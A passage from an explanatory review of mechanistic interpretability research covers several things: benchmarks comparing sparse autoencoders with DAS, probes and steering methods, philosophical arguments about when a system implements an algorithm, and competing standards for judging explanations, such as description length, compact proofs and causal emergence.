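DAS did best on almost every variable, and SAE latents generally did no better than coordinates. The city test is particularly useful because it penalises methods that change too much. Half of its questions are about a property other than the one being changed, so a method that moves Paris to another continent should not also change the language spoken there. Copying the whole vector does badly because it changes everything about the city.

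Mueller and colleagues describe the result as SAE features being no better than neurons, but they use "neurons" broadly, to include the axes of the residual stream. Most of their tests use the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary, so the result does not support using the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied. It is also worse for SAEs than that description suggests, because SAE features failed to beat axes that nobody expects to be meaningful.

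No method convincingly found the carried one. The Gemma scores are at chance, and the Llama scores are only slightly better. The models may store the carry in a form that these methods cannot find, or they may not use a carry. The second explanation is plausible for Llama 3.1 8B, since Feucht and colleagues found that it adds differently from how people add on paper.

Newer entries have changed the top of the ranking. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used MIB. One team added nonlinear steps to DAS. On Llama 3.1 8B, the simpler of its two versions raised the score for a city's continent from 75 to 84, for its country from 58 to 70 and for its language from 63 to 72. It did not help with the carried one in arithmetic, where it scored 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a nonlinear method may learn to compute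 the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for further checks. In the circuit track, the best method depended on the measure.

### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how well they detect a concept and how well they make a model write about it. The benchmark covers 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model writes responses that include it, and the supervised methods learn from these and from ordinary responses. The detection test adds harder cases in which a related word has a different meaning.

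For steering, another language model gives each response between 0 and 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. A fluent, relevant response that mentions the concept awkwardly might get 2, 2 and 1, which gives

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1} = 1.5,$$

but if it leaves the concept out, the overall score is 0.

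For steering a model's output toward a concept, asking the model to include it worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that change activations, only a direction trained for both detection and steering came close to these two. For detection, methods like subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it did best. SAEs were not competitive on either test.

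Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think the SAEs did badly partly because their latents had poor labels. AxBench used existing automatic labels, so a good direction with the wrong label would fail. The researchers instead matched latents to the tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also filtered out latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a steering strength for each latent. These latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, though less well than prompting. This shows that SAEs contain some good steering directions, but the researchers tested only the concepts that the SAE matched best, so someone who needs a particular concept may not find it among them.

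The gap between fine-tuning and simpler changes is also narrowing. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a method called a shift adapter came within 6% of LoRA's steering score on all 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, though LoRA remained better for detection. However, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, so a method could score well while damaging other abilities.

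### Concepts with many values

A concept in AxBench is either present or absent, which suits single directions. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses six concepts that each have many possible values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method has to find a region of the activation space that represents the whole concept. The researchers then pick points from this region, move the model's activations towards them and score the resulting text. They add a score for variety, so a method that only makes the model mention dogs does badly on animals.

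The next table gives the overall score, from 0 to 2. A flat subspace here is a set of directions around the concept's average activation.

| Method | All concepts, Gemma 3 1B | Days, Gemma 3 27B | Days, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.87 | 1.86 |
| Single direction | 1.04 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Flat subspace | 1.59 | 1.76 | 1.81 |
| Curve | not tested | 1.93 | 1.71 |

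Flat subspaces did much better than single directions and SAE latents, but extra dimensions were not the main reason. Subspaces with one dimension usually did nearly as well as those with 16 if they started from the concept's average. In Gemma 3 1B, even picking points in random directions around this average scored 1.39, though this worked much less well in the other models. The test also favours methods that use the average, because it partly replaces the model's activation with the chosen point, and a point near zero lacks much of what a normal activation contains. Researchers usually add a single direction to the activation instead, but Appapogu and colleagues found that this made the outputs much less varied.

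The curve did best on weekdays in the larger Gemma model but did worse than the flat subspace in Llama. The researchers could test it only on concepts with ordered values, and it did better when they supplied all seven days than when they left some out. So even for weekdays, the standard example of a curved concept, a curve does not clearly do better on the common test than a flat region around the right centre.

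### Tests designed for SAEs

*SAEBench* (2025) has the narrower purpose of comparing SAEs with one another. It combines several indirect measures of quality. In one, researchers train a probe to recognise professions from data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. They then remove the latents most closely associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. In another, they switch off the latents that matter most to a probe for one profession and check whether probes for other professions still work.

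Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious problems with both. With 500 latents removed, the scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. Some scores were also very noisy. In five evaluations of the same SAE with 50 latents removed, the measure with several professions averaged 0.094. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083, almost as much as that average, for a single evaluation of each to reliably tell them apart.

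Chanin also trained four variants of one design with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the variants, and four of those seven assess reconstruction, which can improve without the SAE finding better features. The most reliable of the other three uses probes on 113 datasets instead of the original five.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. When Korznikov and colleagues used the original five datasets and allowed a probe only one latent, an SAE with random, fixed decoder directions matched an ordinary one at 0.70 in one setting. Among tens of thousands of latents, some are likely to match a given concept by chance. On the test of editing facts about cities, the SAE with the random decoder scored only 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the ordinary SAE. That test therefore detects some of what SAEs learn, although the looser limit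 of 37 degrees did not lower the score.

### Useful work outside the laboratory test

Measures like these are supposed to indicate whether SAEs will be useful, but researchers can also test usefulness directly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in prompts unlike those in the training data, since people who want to misuse a model can change their wording. An SAE might help here if its latents correspond to real concepts, because a detector built from a few of them would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training examples. But the SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

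*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of datasets. On average, probes that used SAE latents did worse than logistic regression on the original activations. Simple methods without an SAE also achieved similar results to SAEs in finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, where SAEs had initially seemed promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that a future version of SAEs might still prove useful and is reasonable to work towards, but they distinguish this from believing that current SAEs work well.

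### Finding a variable that nobody has named

Most of the methods that beat SAEs start with labelled examples of the concept. DAS requires researchers to specify which variable to look for, and a probe for harmful intent needs examples of harmful prompts. An SAE is trained without such information. For this reason, Mueller and colleagues treat the scores of DAS as an upper reference point for methods that find their units without labels. But the difference in labels does not explain why SAEs failed to beat coordinates in MIB, because the masks for both were trained on the same labels.

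Labels also do not have to cover the whole concept. MAxBench gave each method only some of the animals in its collection, and several methods made Gemma 3 1B write about many others. But someone still had to choose "animals" as the concept. AxBench's 500 concepts were also chosen beforehand, from the labels of SAE latents, so the supervised methods did better on concepts that an SAE and its labellers had already supplied.

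Synthetic data let researchers test directly whether a method discovers the features, because they know every feature in advance. Benchmarks on real models can only score variables that someone has already thought of. For example, a benchmark with a fixed list of variables would have given no credit for finding the latents that led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve for counting characters.

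## What if several incompatible framings pass the same tests?

A perfect benchmark score would show that a proposed variable fits the network, but a different variable might fit equally well. Philosophers encountered an extreme version of this problem long before language models, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

### A rock that computes

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that consists of a list of states and rules for moving between them. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, illustrates the argument with a rock and a machine that alternates between two states, P and Q. The rock's exact physical condition changes slightly all the time. Between 12:00 and 12:06 it therefore passes through seven different conditions, $p_0$ to $p_6$, one at each full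 minute. Now define two broader states:

$$a = p_0 \text{ or } p_2 \text{ or } p_4 \text{ or } p_6, \qquad b = p_1 \text{ or } p_3 \text{ or } p_5.$$

The rock goes through the sequence $abababa$, which matches PQPQPQP. Other groupings would match other machines. John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If these arguments work, saying that a brain or a neural network carries out a particular algorithm is uninformative, because a rock does too.

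Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam had matched the rock to only a single run of the automaton, and that a real implementation must also get the counterfactuals right. If the automaton moves from state P to state Q, the system must move to a state that corresponds to Q whenever it is in one that corresponds to P. The same requirement applies to automaton states that never came up in the run. Putnam's argument does not show that the rock would still have followed the pattern in slightly different surroundings. Interchange interventions apply the same idea to neural networks by putting a network into states it would not have reached on that input.

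Chalmers then showed that counterfactuals are not enough. Imagine one device that always outputs 0 but keeps a list of its inputs, and another machine that works out whether each input is a prime number and then outputs 0 anyway. We can match every possible list to the state the prime-testing machine would be in after receiving those inputs. Different inputs always leave different lists, so the matching never contradicts itself, and it holds even for inputs that nobody ever enters. (The device also needs a dial with several fixed settings, to stand for any states the machine can't reach from its starting point.) By the counterfactual standard, the device tests for primes, although it does no arithmetic.

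Chalmers's solution is to require that the algorithm's state consist of several variables, that each variable have its own physical region in the system, and that the rules hold for every combination of values. Record-keeping can then imitate an algorithm only if every region keeps a record of every other region. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times as long as at the start, so no realistic system could pass this way.

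Chalmers acknowledges that impossibly large record-keepers would still count as implementations, and that requiring separate regions may be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can move a variable from place to place. But some such requirement is necessary, because if each variable could depend in any way on the state of the whole system, dividing the system into parts would no longer help rule out trivial implementations. Researchers who use DAS have already dropped the requirement for separate regions, since they allow a variable to be spread over a whole layer.

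Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, disputes that counterfactuals matter. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time any open physical system matches the states a program goes through on one particular input. Bishop is arguing against the idea that computation could explain conscious experience. The weaker result threatens interpretability less, because researchers usually also want to know what a network would do on other inputs.

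### Two algorithms for one network

In their 2025 paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two results agree.

Now suppose a network does something else. Its hidden layer has two units. The unit $d_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and $d_2$ is 1 if the final answer is "yes". The output copies $d_2$ and ignores $d_1$. Neither unit represents whether the second pair matches, but we can define a new variable, $b_2$, that is 1 whenever the two units are equal:

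| $d_1$: does the first pair match? | $d_2$: is the answer "yes"? | $b_2$: are $d_1$ and $d_2$ equal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

On every normal input, $b_2$ is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. It also passes the swap test. For example, if only the second pair matches in the base input, the units are $(0, 0)$, $b_2$ is 1 and the output is "no". We then set $b_2$ to 0, its value on a source input whose second pair doesn't match, and keep $d_1$ fixed. The only row of the table with $d_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 0$ has $d_2 = 1$, so the units become $(0, 1)$ and the network outputs "yes". The natural algorithm predicts the same output, because now neither pair matches.

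All other swaps succeed too, so the natural algorithm has an IIA of 100%. The account in which the network computes the answer in one step and never uses $d_1$ also has an IIA of 100%. The two accounts differ on whether the network has a variable for the second pair, and we can't use swaps to tell which is right as long as both ways of dividing the layer are allowed. Geiger and colleagues note that many people would feel strongly that this network does not really use the natural algorithm.

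Such cases also arise in networks that weren't designed to produce them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to search the possible explanations exhaustively. Each explanation matched a part of the network, called a circuit, with an algorithm. Many circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from the algorithm instead, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit in several places. All of these explanations met the field's usual criteria, so a researcher who stopped after finding one would have missed the others.

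### Any algorithm for any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. In place of the rotation that DAS uses, they allow any reversible map, however complicated, and prove that some such map aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are:

- different inputs must produce different activations in each layer;
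- from each layer, every possible output must be reachable by some setting of the activations.

The proof works much like Chalmers's device with a list. Under the first condition, a layer's activations identify the input, so the map can look up the value of each of the algorithm's variables on that input and store each value in separate coordinates. After a swap, these values may form a combination that no real input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any activations not already in use, and the second condition ensures that some activations lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The procedure does not depend on how the network computes its answers.

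In the mathematical description of a network, activations are real numbers with unlimited precision, so a layer can hold a complete record of the input without getting any larger. The growth in size that protects Chalmers's account therefore doesn't help here.

The theorem covers networks that give the same answers as the algorithm, but the experiments also found alignments in networks that don't. Sutter and colleagues first repeated the earlier DAS experiments on the task with two pairs. The first layer had been easier to align with the proposed algorithms than later layers when the maps were rotations, but this difference disappeared with more flexible maps. IIA exceeded 80% even in networks with random weights. They also studied the Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the bottle of milk. Their maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models, and they found alignments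 in the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

An untrained model contains no information about who receives the milk, so that information must have come from training the map. A perfect IIA from a flexible map is therefore no evidence about the network. More encouragingly, they also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as a language model's training progressed. Training evidently changes something this kind of test can detect, but we have to look at the map's complexity as well as the score.

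The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between.

### Why data alone cannot settle it

Statisticians found a similar limit when they tried to recover the hidden causes of a set of observations. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence allows only one answer, apart from harmless relabelling. Joshi and colleagues cite theorems by Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) showing that hidden causes are not identifiable from the data without further assumptions.

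In the brightness example, suppose the left and right brightness of pictures vary independently and follow the same bell curve. Contrast and total brightness, scaled as before, then also vary independently and follow bell curves of equal width. Someone searching the data for independent factors therefore has no reason to prefer one pair over the other.

Suppose instead that every brightness between 0 and 1 is equally common. Total brightness can then reach its maximum only if both halves are fully bright, in which case the contrast is zero. Contrast and total are no longer independent, so the search would favour left and right. But this works only if we limit the search to weighted sums of the two. Otherwise, we can stretch each brightness scale unevenly until the values follow a bell curve, rotate the axes, and then undo the stretching. This gives two new independent variables with exactly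 the original distributions, although each one mixes left and right.

Uniqueness therefore requires extra assumptions or information. One can assume that the observations are weighted sums of independent factors that do not follow bell curves. One can also require more than independence, as the two conditions for a natural latent do. Joshi and colleagues rely mainly on observing the factors change. They describe a type of SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in an unknown set of concepts. If these differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, it can't separate them.

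Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can tell them apart with a magnet, but not by looking at or weighing them. Similarly, which variables researchers can identify depends on what they can vary.

### Restricting the map

The most direct reply to Sutter and colleagues is to require the map to be simple, usually linear. This rules out the variable $b_2$ in the network for the two pairs. $b_2$ is 1 when both units are 0 or both are 1, and 0 when they differ, so no weighted sum of the units can represent it. Sutter and colleagues say their result does not hold for linear maps.

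This approach assumes that networks store information linearly. The assumption is reasonable for language models, since Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But they do mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. If the same symbol occurs twice, both copies lie along the same line, so no choice of directions can separate them. The case of a model trained on the board game Othello is more ambiguous. Researchers first reported that it represents the board non-linearly, but others later found a linear representation. Information may therefore look non-linear only because the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

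Requiring linearity prevents researchers from finding every algorithm in every network, but it can still leave several that fit. In the brightness example, left and right, contrast and total, and every other rotation are all linear.

Philosophers have proposed comparable restrictions. Shagrir describes proposals that the physical conditions grouped into one state must resemble each other, or that an established theory, such as circuit theory, must already group them together. Either proposal would rule out the rock, whose state $a$ is an arbitrary collection of physical conditions. Chalmers considered requiring states to be natural but found it hard to define "natural" precisely. Requiring maps to be "simple" is similarly vague until someone specifies how to measure simplicity.

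### Testing on new cases

Geiger and colleagues think the theorem is partly good news. Whenever a network performs a task that an algorithm describes, the proof gives a method for controlling the network through the algorithm's variables. Because this kind of control is much of what we want from a causal explanation, they are inclined to accept that the network implements the algorithm. They add that the method may be too complicated to use, and that Sutter and colleagues failed to find the maps in some networks with several layers, even though the theorem implies that they exist.

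Geiger and colleagues also expect an explanation that is supposed to predict new behaviour to hold on changed versions of the task. If a system solves the task with two pairs by comparing the items within each pair, it should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows, as long as it can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. A model that checks whether a price lies between two limits should do so in Turkish lira as well as in Canadian dollars. Geiger and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how language models would behave on changed versions of a task.

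This requirement rules out maps that fit only the examples they were trained on. For instance, the alignments that Wu and colleagues found in a model with random weights failed completely when the prompts changed. The requirement also helps distinguish between properties that always occur together in the original data. Suppose a network copies its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal. The claim that the second input determines the answer will pass every test until someone tries unequal inputs.

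But to require generalisation, we have to know which new cases belong to the same task. Even then, some rival accounts will agree on all of these cases. The definition of $b_2$ works for every state of the two units, so if the network handles arrows correctly, the accounts with and without $b_2$ will both predict that it does. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we may also need to know how a system learns, which we can't find out by making swaps in a finished network.

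### Claiming less

Joshi and colleagues would have researchers state exactly which quantity they are trying to measure, which interventions they allow, and which explanations the resulting evidence can't tell apart. They compare common claims with what the usual evidence supports:

| Method | Intended claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The latents are a unique set of concepts | The latents are a sparse set of directions that reconstruct the training activations well |
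| Automatic labels | The latent stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts where the latent is active in new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

This proposal rules out conclusions that hold for only some of the explanations that fit. For the network with two pairs, a researcher who allows any map could say that the hidden layer determines the answer, but not that the network compares the second pair. The proposal assumes that researchers can work out which explanations fit. Méloux and colleagues could do this by exhaustive search, but that is impossible in a large language model.

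Another option is to treat a circuit or a feature as a statistical estimate. Researchers would repeat the analysis with different prompts and random seeds, and report how much the result varies. This would expose findings that depend on one lucky run, such as SAE latents that don't reappear with another seed. But it assumes that there is a single right answer, and error bars can't show when that assumption is wrong. In the brightness network, someone who searched only for left and right would find them every time, and someone who searched only for contrast and total would find those every time too.

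Hu and colleagues use repetition differently, to find the level at which an explanation stays consistent. They treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis that later evidence can overturn. In the studies they cite, a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size, even when different components carried it out. In that case, the algorithm is a better candidate for an explanation than a list of components. This approach rules out units that are accidents of one model or training run, but it assumes that whatever stays the same is what matters, and a model's architecture could produce the same pattern every time.

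### Accepting several descriptions

Hu and colleagues also allow that several levels may each capture part of a mechanism. Ordinary computers already have more than one correct description. Chalmers points out that one machine can run several programs at once, or run a program that runs another. Shagrir distinguishes the harmless claim that every object implements some automaton from the claim that every object implements all of them, which would make it uninformative to say that a system carries out a computation. Someone who accepts several descriptions of a network therefore still needs a restriction on maps, or some other rule that excludes most descriptions.

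Danielle Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, argues that people often confuse the question of whether a system has the structure of a certain computation with the question of which computation it performs. A system may have many such structures at once, and what its states represent may help decide which one counts as its computation. For a neural network, this would mean looking beyond the activations, for example at what the inputs stand for and what people use the outputs for. Those facts may not decide between descriptions either, since both accounts of the network with two pairs agree about the inputs, the outputs and the task.

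How much the remaining disagreement matters depends on what someone wants to know. The two accounts of that network translate into each other exactly, so either one can be used to predict its answers. But if an auditor asks whether the network keeps track of the second pair, the answer is "yes" under one account and "no" under the other. The auditor has to decide which maps to allow before the question has an answer.

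## By what standard is one framing better than another?

After an auditor decides which maps to allow, several descriptions of a network may still pass the same tests, as in the brightness example. Researchers have proposed preferring the description that is shortest, has the strongest causal relations, explains best, or is most useful in practice.

### Counting bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, turn the preference for short explanations into a number. Imagine sending a network's activations to a friend. With an SAE, you send the decoder once, and then for each activation vector you send only the active latents and their strengths. The description length is the total number of bits. On a large collection of activations, the one-off cost of the decoder hardly matters, and the cost per vector is at most about

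$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $B$ is the number of bits for each strength and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of saying which latent is active.

For one layer of GPT-2, an existing SAE has 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active at a time. Each active latent takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify which latent it is, so the whole vector takes 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because the SAE recovers only 93% of the variance.

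A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens is the opposite extreme. Only one latent is ever active, so it is as sparse as possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its description length as 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs, though much less than the raw coordinates need. A better argument against this dictionary is that it would have about $10^{602}$ entries, so sending the decoder, which the comparison leaves out, would take more bits than everything else.

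To choose an SAE by this standard, a researcher sets an acceptable error, trains SAEs of different sizes and sparsities that all stay within it, rounds the strengths as coarsely as the error allows, and picks the SAE with the shortest description. Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on pictures of handwritten digits. Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, and very wide ones with few active latents learned something close to whole digits from the training set. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

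Description length also gives a rule for compound latents such as "blue square". A dictionary can have one latent for "blue" and one for "square", or three for "blue only", "square only" and "blue square". If a latent is active with probability $p$, reporting whether it is active costs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something blue and 10% contain a square:

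| Pictures with both | Active latents, two separate | Active latents, with compound | Bits, two separate | Bits, with compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% (usually together) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The compound is sparser in both rows, but it gives a shorter description only when blue things are usually square. This matches the intuition that a combination deserves its own variable if it occurs regularly and not by coincidence. The two standards also give different answers for nested concepts. If half of all pictures show an animal and half of those show a bird, separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per picture on average, while "animal" followed, for animals only, by "is it a bird?" takes 1.5. The second scheme is shorter but less sparse, so an ordinary sparsity penalty would push an SAE towards the first.

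A short code can still be useless as an explanation, just as a compressed file is shorter than the original but harder to read. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, independent additivity, under which the meaning of several latents together should be roughly the sum of their separate meanings. Without it, understanding 25,000 latents could mean checking over 312 million pairs for special interactions, which nobody could do. This requirement is an important part of their standard, and it does not involve counting bits. The bit count also measures how briefly one can restate the activations, which may differ from how briefly one can describe what the network does with them. Parameter decomposition aims for a brief description of what the network does, though there is no settled way to measure that brevity.

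### Shorter proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use explanations of a network to prove that it has at least a certain accuracy. They judge an explanation to be better when the proof is shorter and the guaranteed accuracy is higher.

The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy, and all of them work in much the same way. The attention head's weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so a 12 gets about 12 times as much weight as a 10. The head then copies what it attends to into the output.

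Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its accuracy without using any of this explanation. A shorter proof uses the fact that the network's output is a sum of separate pathways. This means that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs built from them. The shortest proofs also use the rest of the explanation. For instance, because small numbers get little attention, a proof can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one.

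| What the proof relies on | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The fuller explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves out. The explanation treats the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number, which is only approximately true. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues got stronger guarantees for networks that fitted this simplification more closely. So the method penalises inaccurate explanations as well as long ones, whereas a bit count with a fixed error tolerance penalises inaccuracy only indirectly.

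The main obstacle is the small errors that simplification leaves behind. When the researchers simplified each of several matrices separately, the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real combined error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. If so, a good explanation of a large network could still have no short proof. The method also gives no single ranking, since someone has to decide how much guaranteed accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

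### Causal strength

A different standard prefers the variables whose states best determine what happens next. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2013, using a quantity called effective information. To calculate it, set a system to each of its states equally often and measure how much the next state reveals about the state you set:

$$\text{EI} = H(\text{next state}) - H(\text{next state} \mid \text{state you set}).$$

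Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. For example, suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and from the fourth it always stays there. If you set the system to each state equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, so the first term is 2 bits. The second term is the average uncertainty about the next state once you know which state you set. That uncertainty is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits for each of the first three states and 0 for the fourth, so the average is 1.19 bits. Effective information is therefore $2 - 1.19 = 0.81$ bits.

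Merging the first three states into one leaves a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If both are set equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and none once you know which state was set, so effective information is 1 bit. Hoel and colleagues call this increase over the unmerged system causal emergence, and take it to show that a coarser description can have more causal power than the detailed one. In a neural network, such an increase would be a reason to choose a group of neurons as a variable over the individual neurons, even though they determine everything the group does.

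Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee objected in 2022 that the gain comes from the averaging and from an even spread of interventions, which is not part of the system. The example supports this. Setting the merged description's two states equally often means setting the fourth state half the time and each of the others one time in six. If we use those proportions with the detailed description, the two terms are 1.79 and 0.79 bits, and effective information is exactly 1 bit. If we use the original proportions, three-quarters and one-quarter, with the merged description, its effective information is 0.81 bits. With the same interventions, the two descriptions always score equally in this example, and in general a coarser description can never score higher.

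Hoel's 2025 version, Causal Emergence 2.0, treats the descriptions of a system, from the finest to the coarsest, as slices of a single object. It calculates what each adds to the causal account instead of looking for one best scale, as the earlier version did. In the four-state system, merging states does make the next state certain, regardless of how often we set each state. But part of this certainty comes from having fewer possible next states to predict. Merging all four states would make the prediction perfect but uninformative, because only one state would remain. Any such measure therefore also has to give a higher score when different causes have distinct effects.

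Hoel demonstrates the newer theory on small systems of this kind. Applying either version to a language model would require deciding which internal states to set and how often. An even spread over all possible activations would consist almost entirely of states that no real text produces, and interventions are least reliable in those states.

### One pair of descriptions, two rankings

A small change to the four-state system makes causal strength and brevity disagree. Each of the first three states now stays put half the time and moves to each of the other two a quarter of the time. By the original measure, the detailed description now has 0.875 bits of effective information and the merged one has 1 bit, as before, so causal strength still favours merging.

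Suppose we want to record 10,000 steps of this system after it starts in one of the first three states. With the detailed description, each step takes 1.5 bits, or 15,000 in total. The merged description correctly predicts that the system stays in the group, but not which state it is in. If we add that information without using the system's tendency to stay in the same state, each step takes about 1.585 bits, or about 15,850 in total. The detailed description is shorter overall, because the few extra transition probabilities it requires take far fewer than the 850 bits it saves.

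The ranking by length reverses if we only need to know which group the system is in, because the merged description then has zero length per step. Ayonrinde and colleagues make the same choice when they set an acceptable error, since which description is shortest depends on what information can be lost.

### What makes an explanation good

Philosophers of science have long asked why one explanation is better than another that fits the same facts, and some researchers hope to use their answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the field should look for explanations that concern the network itself, refer to things that are really in it, trace the causal steps from input to output, and can be refuted.

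The last property gives a reason to prefer one description over another, such as the V-shape label for the cat and car neuron over an ever-growing chain of similarities. Because an explanation must trace causal steps, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer. A lookup table of a network's answers would be only behaviourally faithful.

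However, judging explanatory faithfulness requires a map between the algorithm's steps and the network's activations, so we still have to decide which maps to allow. Under a permissive map, both accounts of the network that compares two pairs match its activations at every step.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), connects these virtues to compact proofs. A more precise explanation gives a tighter guarantee, the method directly favors accurate and simple explanations, and a useful guarantee generally requires a causal account of the mechanism. Compact proofs are therefore the closest thing to a test of several virtues at once, but so far only for very small networks.

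The search for such explanations also assumes that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. The principle doesn't cover cases where a network may have memorised answers or may rely on a collection of unreliable shortcuts, since there may be no neat algorithm to find.

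Researchers have taught chess grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts and have explained a few mechanisms in detail, such as the one for counting characters. Both results mildly support the conjecture. But researchers tend to publish the mechanisms they managed to understand, so these cases are weak evidence about the rest. If the conjecture fails for some part of a network, nobody will be able to understand the most faithful variables there, and a researcher will have to give up either faithfulness or clarity.

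### Usefulness

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming to reverse engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose judging methods by what they achieve on a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future models.

Their own work on SAEs was one reason. They had spent much of 2024 trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and they came to think this had taught them little. Nobody could say what a smaller but nonzero error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome, such as detecting harmful prompts, where SAEs did worse than ordinary probes. In the bit counts for GPT-2, SAE latents gave much shorter descriptions than raw coordinates. Together, these results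 suggest that a shorter description need not be more useful, although they come from different models.

They also see obstacles to any complete account. Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, networks compensate when researchers disable a part, and current models write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain. Meanwhile, the models have begun to show safety-relevant behaviour that researchers can study directly.

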